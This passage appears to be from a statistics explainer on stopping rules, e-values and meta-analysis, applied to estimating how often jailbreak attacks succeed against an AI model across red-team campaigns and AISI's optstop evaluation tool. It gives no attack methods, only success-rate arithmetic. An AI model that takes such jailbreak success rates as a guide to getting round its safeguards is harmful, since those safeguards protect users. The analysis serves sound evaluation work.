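The experiment also had three rules, fixed in advance, for abandoning a broken run. One applied if more than 20% of the training attacks were invalid three times in a row. Tava planned to keep any run that ended this way and count it as failing the diversity criterion. No run triggered these rules, but the plan mattered because deleting abandoned runs would have left the record incomplete.

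### When stopping is informative

Stopping is *informative* when the stopping factor contains p, so that the decision to stop provides information about the rate beyond that in the recorded results. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer introduced the term in 1961. Berger and Wolpert warn that people often mistakenly call a rule informative whenever the number of observations provides information about the unknown. By that standard almost every rule would qualify. For example, B needed 120 attempts to get three successes, which suggests a low rate, because at a rate of 10% it would have needed about 30 on average. The likelihood already includes this information, because the 120 attempts are in B's record.

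In their example of an informative rule, a process produces successes with probability either 0.49 or 0.51. Results arrive about once a second if the probability is 0.49 and about once an hour if it is 0.51. The experimenter stops at the first result to arrive after one minute, which gives around 61 results at the faster speed and almost always just one at the slower speed. A set of 60 results therefore practically proves that the probability is 0.49, whatever the results are. An analyst who looked only at successes and failures would miss this, although even 60 straight successes would favour 0.51 by a factor of only 11. Recording the arrival times and treating them as data solves the problem, because stopping then depends only on the record and the likelihood of the arrival times contains the missing evidence.

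A more natural example comes from Harry Roberts, who published it in 1967, and the textbook *Bayesian Statistics* uses it to introduce the subject. A lake contains an unknown number N of fish. Biologists have tagged some of them and put them back, and they now net a sample and count the tagged fish in it. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that there are 100 tagged fish in the lake and that the net brings up 50 fish, of which 10 are tagged. One fifth of the catch is tagged, so presumably one fifth of the lake is tagged too, and N is about 500. More formally, the probability of 10 tagged fish in a random sample of 50 is

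C(100, 10) × C(N − 100, 40) / C(N, 50)

which is highest when N is about 500.

This calculation treats the 50 as given. In Roberts's example nobody chose it. Each fish has the same chance π of ending up in the net, independently of the others, so the size of the catch has its own probability:

C(N, 50) × π^50 × (1 − π)^(N − 50)

The probability of the catch size acts as the stopping factor, and it depends on N because the net catches more fish when the lake holds more. Suppose the biologists know from long experience that the net catches 8% of the fish in a lake. The average catch would then be 40 in a lake of 500 fish and 48 in a lake of 600. The catch of 50 favours 600 over 500 by a factor of 3.4, while the tags favour 500 over 600 by a factor of 1.2. Together they favour 600 by a factor of 2.7, and the full likelihood peaks at about 600. Ignoring the size of the catch would lower the estimate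 by about 100 fish.

The answer depends on what the biologists know about the net. If they know nothing about π and consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the stopping factor averages 1/(N + 1). This favours 500 over 600 by a factor of only 1.2, so ignoring it would do little harm. An analyst who knows that a stopping rule is informative therefore still needs a model of how stopping depends on the unknown quantity, and the conclusion can be sensitive to that model.

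Berger and Wolpert believe that informative stopping is rare in practice, provided that the data include everything the experimenter observed. This condition is hard for red teams to meet. Many publish only verdicts or totals, while the people who decide when to stop have read the model's responses, talked to its developer and perhaps tried the model beforehand.

### Budgets and successes

A budget of 200 attempts, like A's, is ignorable if whoever set it knew nothing relevant about p. If a developer instead tested its models in secret, then paid for 200 outside attempts on models that did badly and 2,000 on models that did well, A's small budget would be evidence of a weak model. Publishing the secret test results would solve the problem, since the budget would then depend only on recorded results. If they stayed secret, an analyst would need to model how the developer sets budgets.

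Rules that stop a campaign at the first success, the third success or a chosen level of precision depend only on recorded verdicts, so they are ignorable. The log should keep the original verdicts beside any corrections, because the original verdicts determined when the campaign stopped. If C's only success were later found to be a false positive, a log with only the corrected verdict would show 40 failures from a team that was supposed to continue until it succeeded. When verdicts can be wrong, estimating the true rate also requires the judge's error rates.

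### Deadlines and interruptions

Deadlines are harder to classify because successes and failures can take different amounts of time. A successful conversation ends as soon as the model complies, while a tester may spend an hour on one that eventually fails. Whether a deadline is informative in this situation depends on what happens to the attempt in progress when time runs out.

If the team finishes the attempt in progress at the deadline and counts it, the deadline is ignorable. The stopping factor is the probability that the recorded successes and failures would reach the deadline during the last attempt and not before. It depends on how long successes and failures each take. If those times don't vary with p, the factor doesn't contain p, and the team doesn't need to have recorded the times.

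If the team discards the unfinished attempt, the deadline becomes informative. Long attempts are more likely to be in progress at the deadline, so the discarded ones will include too many failures. In an extreme case, successes take 8 minutes, failures take 40 minutes, and each session lasts 30 minutes. No failure would finish in time, so the success rate among finished attempts would be 100%, however low p was.

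For one long campaign the effect is tiny, since only one attempt is missing. Even if each of the 464 participants in the Gray Swan competition had abandoned one attempt at a deadline, the abandoned attempts would have amounted to less than 0.2% of the total. The problem is serious only when teams run many short sessions. To correct for it, testers should log when each unfinished attempt began. If an attempt had lasted t minutes when the session closed, its contribution to the likelihood is

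p × (chance that a success takes longer than t) + (1 − p) × (chance that a failure takes longer than t)

The two chances have to come from a model of how long attempts take. Finished attempts can help estimate this model if the analysis accounts for the missing long attempts.

A deadline can also be informative, like Berger and Wolpert's clock. Suppose that extra safety checks make some models both slower and harder to break. A team with a fixed amount of time will make fewer attempts against those models, so a low number of attempts suggests a low p. Recorded response times would make the deadline ignorable, but the analyst would still have to model the link between speed and vulnerability to use all the information in the data.

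Sometimes a technical fault ends an attempt. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) examined 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same vulnerable system. Its give-up rate, defined as the share of runs that ended within three steps, was 29% for Claude. Most of these runs ended because Claude's servers were overloaded and the testing software stopped after repeated errors, so the paper warns against reading the 29% as a measure of Claude's behaviour. Counting such runs as failed attacks would bias a success rate downwards. Leaving them out is reasonable if an overload is equally likely to interrupt a run that would have succeeded and one that would have failed. If failures take longer, they are more exposed to overloads, and the analyst faces the same problem as with a deadline. The log should therefore give the cause and time of each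 interruption.

### Unlogged attempts, tips and hunches

Most teams try a few attacks before they start keeping records. If they start logging at a time agreed in advance, regardless of what the early attempts produced, omitting the early results loses information but doesn't distort the likelihood of the logged ones.

Early results affect the analysis if they determine whether there is a logged campaign. Suppose that C's team first made 60 unrecorded attempts and would have reported any success to the developer instead of running a campaign. The existence of the campaign then implies that all 60 failed. This multiplies C's likelihood by (1 − p)^60, giving p × (1 − p)^99, and lowers its peak from 2.5% to 1%. Adding the 60 failures to the log would correct the analysis. An analyst who knows only that there were some unsuccessful early attempts has to assign probabilities to how many there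 were.

Outsiders may suspect unlogged attempts even when there were none. Gandenberger imagines a drug company scientist who stops a trial as soon as the results look good, and a regulator who suspects she would have used such a risky rule only if an unreported pilot study had gone badly. Her rule is then informative for the regulator, because it affects his beliefs about the drug even after he has taken the reported data into account. It isn't informative for her, since she knows whether there was a pilot. Similarly, a reader might wonder whether C's team chose to stop at its first success because private attempts had shown that successes were hard to get. A team can remove the suspicion by publishing its stopping rule before the campaign starts, along with a log of any earlier attempts.

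A tip from the developer can have a similar effect. Imagine that D's team stopped at 300 attempts because the developer told it that 340 internal attempts, with the same kinds of goals and attacks, had all failed. If the developer would have sent this message only after 340 failures, the stopping factor contains (1 − p)^340. Including it in the joint likelihood of the four campaigns changes the exponent of 1 − p from 653 to 993, and the peak moves from 1.06% to 0.70%. The best solution is to obtain the developer's log and treat it as a fifth set of data. D's decision to stop then depends on recorded results and has no further effect. The analyst must be careful not to include the 340 failures twice, once as data and once through the stopping factor. (A tip about which attack to try is another matter, because it changes the chance of success instead of the decision to stop.)

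The hardest case is a tester who stops because the system seems robust. If this impression comes only from the failures in the log, the decision is ignorable. But testers also notice how firmly a model refuses, and whether it ever begins to comply before refusing. Suppose D's tester, influenced by these unrecorded signs, would stop at attempt 300 with probability 80% if the true rate were 0.1%, but only 20% if it were 1%. D's 300 failures favour 0.1% over 1% by a factor of 15. The decision to stop would multiply this factor by 4, to 60.

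In practice, nobody knows the 80% and the 20%. Saving the full responses helps, because a second reader can score them for near misses. The analyst can then add those scores to the data, with a model of how they relate to p, and stopping becomes ignorable if the tester's decision depended on nothing outside the data. But the model may be hard to justify, and the tester's impression may rest on details that the scores leave out. It's easier to prevent the problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance, or by leaving the decision to stop to a colleague who sees only the logged verdicts.

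## Why statisticians disagree about ignoring the stopping rule

Someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. If the plan was to toss 12 times, the p-value for a bias towards heads is the chance that a fair coin gives 9 or more heads in 12 tosses, which is (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096, or 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin gives at least 9 heads before its third tail. That happens when the first 11 tosses include no more than two tails, which has probability (1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048, or 0.033. By the usual 5% standard, the result is significant under the second plan but not the first. The two likelihood functions are proportional, so according to the likelihood principle the evidence is the same.

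Campaign B has the same structure, with successful attacks in place of tails. Suppose the developer wants to show that the success rate is below 6%. At a true rate of 6%, a team with a fixed budget of 120 attempts would have three or fewer successes 6.6% of the time. A team that stops at its third success would need 120 or more attempts 2.4% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper limits on the rate are 6.3% for the fixed budget and 5.2% for B's rule.

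In the other direction, a critic who wants to show that the rate is above 1% gets the same p-value, 12%, under both plans, because reaching the third success by attempt 120 is the same event as having at least three successes in 120 attempts.

### The case for ignoring it

Berger and Wolpert describe a scientist who brings a statistician 100 measurements with an average two standard errors from zero. The p-value is about 0.046, just under the usual threshold. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant, and the scientist replies that the next step would have been to take another 100 measurements. That plan has two chances to produce a false positive. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the threshold for each test must be 2.18 standard errors, so the result is no longer significant, even though the data are the same and the second 100 measurements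 were never taken. Berger and Wolpert find it strange to analyse hard data by guessing what the experimenter was thinking.

In 1962, Allan Birnbaum supported this intuition by deriving it from two principles that many users of p-values accept. The first, *sufficiency*, is that two results with the same sufficient summary provide the same evidence. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once you know it, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on the unknown quantity. Campaign A's total is sufficient if its attempts are independent, because every ordering of 3 successes among 200 attempts is then equally likely at any value of p.

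The second is *conditionality*. If a coin toss chooses between two experiments, only the one performed matters. Berger and Wolpert give an example that goes back to the statistician David Cox, in which a coin toss decides whether a sample goes to a laboratory in New York or one in California. If the sample goes to California, what the New York laboratory might have found is irrelevant.

Campaign B can illustrate the proof. A hypothetical team tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the team makes exactly 120 attempts, and if it lands tails, the team keeps making attempts until its third success.

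1. Two possible outcomes are "heads, then three successes in 120 attempts" and "tails, then the third success on attempt 120". The first is 40 times as probable as the second, whatever p is.
2. Take a summary of the data that merges these two outcomes into a single entry and leaves every other outcome alone. Anyone who sees the merged entry should give odds of 40 to 1 that the coin landed heads. Those odds don't involve p, so the summary is sufficient, and the two outcomes provide the same evidence about p.
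3. By conditionality, the coin toss makes no difference to either outcome. A team that always planned 120 attempts therefore has the same evidence as campaign B.

The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods, so sufficiency and conditionality together imply the likelihood principle. Anyone who rejects that principle must therefore reject at least one of the two. Berger and Wolpert also prove the converse, that the likelihood principle implies both sufficiency and conditionality.

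### Objections to the proof

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, denies that the proof is sound. Step 2 uses the probabilities of the whole coin-toss experiment, which includes both designs, while Step 3 uses only those of the design that the team carried out. In Mayo's view, a frequentist can use either set of probabilities but can't combine them in one argument, so the proof doesn't establish that B and the fixed-budget team have the same evidence.

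In 1986 the statistician Michael Evans and two colleagues derived the likelihood principle from a generalised conditionality principle alone, without sufficiency. In 2013 Evans raised a different objection to Birnbaum's theorem. He argued that it leaves out a necessary assumption, and that adding this assumption makes the result depend on a known defect of conditionality. The defect is that an experiment can often be split into parts in more than one way, and the different ways can conflict.

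In 2015, Gandenberger published a new proof of the likelihood principle, meant to avoid some of the standard replies to Birnbaum's proof. He also answered the charge that Birnbaum's proof is fallacious, and he urged caution about using such proofs against frequentist methods. There is still no consensus, and much of the disagreement is about what "evidence" should mean. A proof is unlikely to persuade a statistician who mainly wants methods with known error rates.

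By 1969 Birnbaum himself had rejected the conditionality principle in the form his proof used, and the likelihood principle with it. He wanted a concept of evidence under which strong evidence for a false claim would be rare, and the likelihood principle does not accommodate that requirement.

In another of Berger and Wolpert's examples, two experiments test the same pair of hypotheses, and each has three possible outcomes. In both, outcome 1 favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 10. If a statistician accepts the first hypothesis only after outcome 1, they will reject it when it is true 10% of the time in one experiment and 74% of the time in the other. Berger and Wolpert agree that the experiment with the 10% error rate is more likely to be informative, but once outcome 1 has occurred, they draw the same conclusion from either experiment.

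The philosopher Andrew Backe takes a middle position. He argues that the stopping rule still matters for judging an experiment's reliability, meaning how well we can expect it, before we run it, to distinguish between hypotheses. He therefore argues that both Bayesians and frequentists should find some plans for *optional stopping* unacceptable, where researchers look at the results so far to decide whether to collect more. A developer commissioning a red team could reasonably ask for a fixed budget and later ignore the stopping rule in the analysis.

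### Testing until the result is significant

The most common objection to the stopping rule principle concerns an experimenter who continues until the data look convincing. A post on Mayo's blog, *who is allowed to cheat* (2013), quotes Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman, who held that the data mean the same thing whether the sample size was fixed or the experimenter was waiting for a criterion that was "sure to be satisfied sooner or later". In reply to the complaint that stopping rules are intentions locked in someone's head, the post argues that they seem that way only to people who have no means of taking error probabilities into account.

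Ignoring the stopping rule can raise a red team's chance of rejecting a true claim. Suppose a model's true success rate is 1%, as its developer says, and the team wants to show that it is higher. After every attempt, the team computes a p-value as if the number of attempts had been fixed in advance, and it stops once the value is 5% or less. One success within the first 5 attempts is enough, as are two within 35, three within 82, four within 137 or five within 198. The team has a 14% chance of rejecting the developer's claim within 200 attempts. With no limit on attempts, it is certain to do so eventually.

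A likelihood analysis of the same records gives weaker evidence against a 1% success rate. If the team succeeds on its third attempt and stops, the p-value is 3%, but the record is only 2.9 times as likely under a 3% rate as under a 1% rate, which few people would call a refutation of the 1% rate.

Berger and Wolpert consider a version harder for their own side. An experimenter samples from a normal distribution until the average is, say, three standard errors from zero, which must happen eventually. An analyst who ignores the stopping rule and uses a flat prior then reports the usual 95% interval, which never contains zero, even when the true mean is zero. Berger and Wolpert accept that the experimenter can do this honestly.

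They have two replies. First, if the mean is zero, the experimenter will probably need an enormous sample. Second, an analyst who thinks zero is a serious possibility should give it its own prior probability, which a flat prior doesn't do. In their example, the average of 10,000 observations is three standard errors from zero. Each observation has a variance of 1, and the prior for non-zero means is a normal distribution with a variance of 10. If zero starts with a probability of 50%, the data raise it to about 78%, although a standard test would give a p-value of 0.003. With so large a sample, the prior for non-zero means puts most of its probability on values that fit the data even worse than zero does.

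This answers the objection for an analyst who has identified the special value in advance, but the answer depends heavily on the prior. Red teams often have an obvious candidate for that value, such as the rate the developer claims. However, an experimenter who keeps sampling until the results favor a chosen conclusion may still mislead an analyst who uses a general-purpose prior for convenience.

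### What stopping does to estimates

Stopping on a success biases a campaign's observed rate upwards. If the true rate is 1%, teams that follow B's rule will report about 1.5% on average. The standard correction subtracts one from both the successes and the attempts, which changes B's estimate from 3/120 (2.5%) to 2/119 (1.7%).

To see why this works, multiply the estimate 2/(n − 1) by the probability that the third success comes on attempt n:

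2/(n − 1) × C(n − 1, 2) × p^3 × (1 − p)^(n − 3) = p × (n − 2) × p^2 × (1 − p)^(n − 3)

Everything after the first p on the right is the probability that the second success comes on attempt n − 1. These probabilities add up to 1 over all values of n, so the average estimate is exactly p.

The bias is larger for teams like C, which stop at their first success. If N is the number of attempts, each team reports a rate of 1/N, and the average report is

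E[1/N] = −p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

At p = 1%, this gives the 4.7% mentioned earlier. Fewer than 10% of teams succeed within ten attempts, but they contribute 2.9 of the 4.7 percentage points. Pooling the counts of a hundred such teams removes almost all of the bias, leaving an expected rate of about 1.01%.

Frequentists see such biases as a reason to adjust for the stopping rule. Defenders of the likelihood principle doubt that unbiasedness is valuable. For a team that stops at its first success, the only unbiased estimate of the success rate is 100% if the first attempt works and 0% otherwise. C's unbiased estimate would therefore be 0%, even though its attack eventually succeeded.

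Berger and Wolpert also argue that adjusting for the stopping rule can increase an analyst's expected error. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a team makes a fixed 120 attempts or follows B's rule. Either plan could produce a log in which the third success comes on attempt 120. An analyst who corrects for bias reports 2.5% for this log under the fixed plan and 1.7% under B's rule. Reporting the midpoint, 2.1%, under both plans would give a smaller expected squared error at every value of p between 0 and 1. The two plans produce this log with equal probability, so the coin toss contains no information about p, and letting it change the estimate only adds noise.

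Statisticians disagree less about how to pool results in practice than about the theory. An analyst who has the counts should total the successes and the attempts across campaigns that share a success rate, and should avoid averaging the percentages published by teams that stopped on a success.

### Three meanings of "Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping"

Bayesians often say that optional stopping is no problem for them. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish three meanings of this claim. All three concern the *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If a hypothesis allows a range of rates, the probability of the data under it is an average over the prior on those rates.

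Independence from the stopping rule means that, with a fixed prior, the same data give the same posterior odds under any stopping rule. This is the stopping rule principle applied to Bayes factors.

Posterior odds can stay calibrated even when the stopping rule depends on the data. If someone simulates many experiments, half under each hypothesis, and collects all those that end with posterior odds of 3 to 1, the favoured hypothesis should be true three times as often as the other in that collection. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tested this in 2014 with 40,000 simulated experiments that stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, and the odds were still accurate. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that this holds for any stopping rule if the prior doesn't depend on the rule. However, the simulated rates or effects must come from the analyst's prior.

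**Control of false positives.** If the hypothesis is a single value, such as p = 1%, and it is true, the Bayes factor against it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The red team that tested for significance after every attempt could use this threshold and continue as long as it liked, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim. The e-values in the next section generalise this guarantee. If the hypothesis covers many values, such as "p is at most 1%", an ordinary Bayes factor gives the guarantee only on average over the prior, and the error rate for some of those values can exceed 5%.

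Hendriksen and colleagues think the first two properties may be enough for exploratory work. They advise caution when decisions about health or money depend on the result, because most researchers choose their priors partly for convenience and would want guarantees that hold even if the prior is wrong.

de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show what can go wrong with such priors. They repeated Rouder's type of simulation for a Bayesian t-test, a comparison of an average with a fixed value, using a popular default prior for the size of the effect. When they drew the true effects from that prior, the odds were accurate. They then gave every experiment with a real effect the same plausible effect size. With a fixed sample size, the odds were slightly off. With optional stopping, they were badly off, and experiments that stopped early reported odds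 that were too high on average.

The default priors that change with the stopping rule, mentioned earlier, cause a more basic problem. For a fixed number of attempts, Jeffreys' prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). For a campaign that stops at a set number of successes, the corresponding prior puts infinite weight on values of p near zero, so it isn't a probability distribution. An analyst who doesn't know the stopping rule can't tell which prior to use, and even the first kind of independence no longer holds.

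Few people seem to believe these priors literally. The fixed-sample version makes rates within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as probable as rates between 49% and 51%. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the rate is in the first group and loses a dollar if it is in the second. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior whether they would take the bet, and most refused.

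Choosing one prior before the campaign keeps it from changing with the stopping rule. Choosing a realistic prior is harder, since nobody knows precisely what to expect of a new model. Repeating the analysis with several plausible priors at least shows how much the answer depends on the prior.

### Must Bayesians ignore the stopping rule?

The philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out in 2003 that the usual argument for Bayesians to ignore stopping rules contains a hidden assumption about how to measure the support that data give a hypothesis. The stopping rule doesn't change the posterior, but some of the many measures of support that philosophers have proposed depend on the probability of the data themselves, which the rule can change.

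One of these is Rudolf Carnap's measure, which is the joint probability of the hypothesis and the data minus the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that rates of 1% and 2.5% are equally likely beforehand, and that the data are B's totals. The posterior probability of 2.5% is 72% whether the team had a fixed budget or stopped at its third success, as B did. But Carnap's measure of support for 2.5% is about 40 times as high under the fixed budget (0.035) as under B's rule (0.0009).

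So Bayesians can let stopping rules matter without giving up Bayes' rule. But using Carnap's measure to do this has a serious drawback, because the measure would also shrink if the team published the order of its successes as well as the totals, although the order gives no information about p in this model. *Stopping Rule and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2024) finds that uninformative stopping rules sometimes affect Carnap's measure and two others, but do not affect three common measures, which are based respectively on the difference between the probabilities before and after the data, the ratio of those probabilities, and the likelihood ratio. The article argues that these three are better measures anyway.

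### Optional stopping at the UK AI Security Institute

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) cites the stopping rule principle as a key reason for using Bayesian methods in optstop, AISI's tool for ending an evaluation when its estimate is precise enough. By default, the tool ends testing when the 97% credible interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. It also ends testing when the interval has almost stopped shrinking, which it checks by fitting a line to the interval's recent widths. Otherwise, testing continues to the end of the planned budget. AISI says that the tool records the reason for every decision to stop.

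The savings of 57% to 97% mentioned earlier come from nine evaluations. Pilditch ran each in full, almost always with 2,000 trials, and noted when the tool would have stopped it. In the three evaluations with pass-or-fail scoring, the kind most like red teaming, the tool would have saved between 59% and 84% of the trials. The shortened runs gave scores that differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average. That difference hardly matters for a benchmark score of 50%, but it would be more than half of the pooled rate for campaigns A to D.

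Pilditch applies the stopping rule principle only to optstop's model for combining test items, which has a fixed prior, because the prior used to decide when to stop repeating a single item depends on the results so far. Pilditch also ran simulations of the model for pass-or-fail scores to check how often its intervals contained the true value, which a frequentist would want to know. Intervals with a nominal probability of 94% did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited sample sizes and stresses that optstop guarantees the width of an interval, not how often it contains the true value.

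Precision is a poor reason to stop when successes are rare. In a simplified version of the first rule, with a single success rate and a flat prior, 68 straight failures would make the interval narrow enough to stop. But a model with a true rate of 1% would produce 68 straight failures half the time. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool's safeguard multiplies the width by five and makes the second stopping rule stricter by the same factor. In the simplified version, the team would then need 348 straight failures, which a model with a 1% rate would produce only 3% of the time, so Campaign D, with 300, would have to continue.

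None of the nine evaluations tested this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested it on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated the rate at 2.7%. Adding the safeguard made it run for 910 trials and estimate 0.8%. The safeguard in this experiment applied to any estimate below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger the default safeguard, so red teams that expect very low rates may want to raise the threshold.

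## Tests that stay valid however a campaign stops

A statistician who wants a known error rate normally has to know why each campaign stopped. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a measure of evidence that works without this knowledge, and explains it as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. A team can check the measure after every attempt and stop whenever it likes, and the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis stays below a limit chosen in advance.

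### Betting against a hypothesis

Suppose a developer claims that at most 1% of attempts succeed. A sceptic who suspects a rate of 3% starts with $1 and, before the first attempt, bets 3 cents on success and 97 cents on failure. The odds are fair for a rate of exactly 1%, so a success pays 100 times the money bet on it and a failure pays 1/0.99 times the money bet on it. A success therefore turns the $1 into $3, and a failure turns it into 0.97/0.99 of a dollar, or about 98 cents. Before each later attempt, the sceptic divides the current total in the same proportions.

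If the true rate is 1%, the stake after one attempt averages

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

At lower rates the average is below 1, so the sceptic can't expect to profit by betting against a true claim. An *e-value* is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The sceptic's final stake is an e-value against the developer's claim. An *e-process* is a running stake that gives an e-value at whatever point the campaign stops.

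Campaign C's rule, which ends testing at the first success, does not favour the sceptic when the true rate is 1%, even though the last bet always wins. If the success comes on attempt n, the final stake is 3 × (0.97/0.99)^(n − 1). At a true rate of 1%, this happens with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(n − 1). The product of the two is 0.03 × 0.97^(n − 1), which sums to exactly 1 over all n, so the expected final stake equals the starting stake. Gains from early successes are balanced by campaigns that lose most of the stake before they succeed.

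*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a test. If the hypothesis is true, the stake has a chance of at most α of *ever* reaching 1/α. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If a sceptic who stops at $20 got there more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 to the average final stake. The other cases can't contribute less than zero, so the average would exceed $1, which is impossible in a fair game.

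In the last section, the red team that computed an ordinary p-value after every attempt had a 14% chance of rejecting a true rate of 1% within 200 attempts. With the betting test, that team would need three successes within 17 attempts, four within 72, five within 127, six within 182 or seven within 200 to reject that rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of meeting any of these thresholds is about 1.8%.

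The guarantee requires only that, if the developer's claim is true, each attempt has at most a 1% chance of success given everything that happened before it. The attempts don't have to be independent, and the success rate can vary. The sceptic may change the bet between attempts, as long as each bet is set before the result it applies to. Someone who looked at the results and then chose 3% because it gave the highest stake would lose the guarantee.

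A conventional test at the 5% level is also a bet, but it pays $20 per dollar staked if the result is significant and nothing otherwise. A non-significant result therefore leaves no money to bet on another campaign. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2025) illustrates the difference with CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine trial, which counted 83 infections in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group. The US regulator wanted an efficacy of at least 50% and evidence that it was above 30%, and the trial's results didn't rule out 30%. A bet on 50% efficacy against 30% would have turned each dollar into $1.84, which could then have been bet on a later trial.

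### Combining campaigns A to D

An analyst may multiply the e-values of independent campaigns. Under the hypothesis being tested, the product averages at most 1, as a gambler who carries winnings from one fair slot machine to the next can't expect a profit, even if the results so far determine which machine comes next. The same holds for successive campaigns if each e-value averages at most 1 under that hypothesis, whatever the earlier campaigns found. A second team may therefore read the first team's results before deciding whether to start and how long to continue.

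An analyst cannot multiply two e-values that come from the same attempts, for example from two analyses of one log. The analyst can average them instead, because an average of e-values is always an e-value, but must choose the weights before seeing the data.

The sceptic's bet on 3% gives these results:

| Campaign | Successes | Failures | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 197 | 0.48 |
| B | 3 | 117 | 2.48 |
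| C | 1 | 39 | 1.35 |
| D | 0 | 300 | 0.002 |
| A to C multiplied | 7 | 353 | 1.6 |
| A to D multiplied | 7 | 653 | 0.004 |

Campaigns A to C turn $1 into about $1.60, far below the $20 needed to reject the developer's claim at the 5% level. Three more successes in a row would be enough. D's 300 failures then reduce the stake to less than half a cent, and reaching $20 would then take eight successes in a row. Averaging the four e-values instead gives 1.08. Averaging keeps heavy losses in one campaign from wiping out the evidence in another, but the average grows more slowly when several campaigns all give evidence against the claim.

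Campaign E has no e-value because the number of failures is unknown. Its five successes would multiply the stake by 243, but the stake would end above $1 only if the bounty hunters failed fewer than 270 times.

### What a low e-value means

D's e-value of 0.002 means that the bet on a 3% rate lost, but it doesn't prove that the developer's claim is true. That bet shrinks the stake in the long run whenever the true rate is below about 1.8%, so it would usually lose against a model with a rate of 1.5%, even though the claim is false for that model.

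A badly chosen bet can lose money even when the model is much worse than the developer claims. Suppose 5 of a campaign's 100 attempts succeed. Betting on a 3% success rate would turn $1 into $35, enough to reject the developer's claim. Betting on a 30% rate would leave about a hundred-thousandth of a cent, because each failed attempt would lose 29% of the money remaining.

Showing that the rate is low requires a bet in the other direction. To test the hypothesis that the rate is at least 3%, a supporter of the developer can bet on 1%. Each success then divides the stake by 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.97. A $1 stake grows to about $456 over campaign D and to about $280 over all four campaigns, well over $20.

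This rejects a *global null hypothesis*, one that makes the same claim about every campaign, here that the rate was at least 3%. Rejecting it doesn't show that the average rate was below 3%, or that the rate was below 3% in any campaign other than D. Campaigns A to C alone would have turned the supporter's dollar into 62 cents. If D's goals were harder than the others, the results are compatible with a rate of 3% in A, B and C. A global null can be useful for deciding whether a claim holds in every campaign, but someone who wants the average rate has to estimate it and decide what to average over.

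### ALL-IN meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, usually medical trials. In ALL-IN meta-analysis (Anytime Live and Leading INterim), ter Schure and Grünwald multiply e-values across trials. Researchers can update the analysis after every new observation, include trials that are still running, and use the current result to decide whether to start, extend or stop a trial. They can also keep adding trials without a maximum, whereas the older sequential methods fix a maximum amount of data in advance and can't validly continue beyond it. Each ALL-IN update must include all the data collected so far.

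*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) describes the first application, which tested during the COVID-19 pandemic whether the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis also protected healthcare workers from coronavirus infection. Before seeing any results, a steering committee set the smallest effect of interest at a 20% reduction in risk and the e-value threshold at 400, which corresponds to α = 0.25%. It decided whether to admit each trial before anyone in the discussion knew that trial's results. The committee analyzed trials in elderly people separately because the vaccine might help one group and harm the other, and opposite effects cancel when e-values are multiplied.

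ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, report the outcome. By the end of 2020, when no trial had finished, interim data from South Africa and the Netherlands were enough to conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit. The 2022 analysis of seven trials estimated the infection risk in the vaccinated group at 0.98 times that in the placebo group, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.27. Five of the seven trials had stopped recruiting early, perhaps because of disappointing results. The interval's guarantee holds whatever their reasons were.

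Such an interval is called *anytime-valid*. It contains every value that a betting test has not rejected, and in at least 95% of cases it covers the true value at every update, however many there are. It is wider than a standard interval, which extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. An ALL-IN interval extends about three, and more when data are scarce. For the BCG trials, a standard interval would have run from 0.83 to 1.16, and narrowing the ALL-IN interval to that width would take about 2.4 times as much data. In the CureVac trial, the company's planned analysis put the vaccine's efficacy between 25% and 57%, while the anytime-valid interval runs from 17% to 62%.

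ter Schure and colleagues argue that the total number of participants need not be much larger on average, because some analyses can stop much earlier than planned. That helps only if someone is able to stop early. They give an example where the method would be a waste: five trials of a treatment for mpox, which researchers launched under a common protocol without knowing one another's results. The outbreak had ended and further trials were unlikely, so ordinary intervals were valid. A developer that commissions five red teams at once, all with fixed budgets, is in the same position.

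### Campaigns that exist because of earlier results

Results can influence which studies exist, as well as when each one stops. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) calls the resulting distortion *accumulation bias* and simulates series of studies of a treatment that has no effect. In the simulation, a significant positive result always led to another study, and a significant negative result never did. A non-significant result led to another study 10% of the time after the first study and 2% of the time after later ones.

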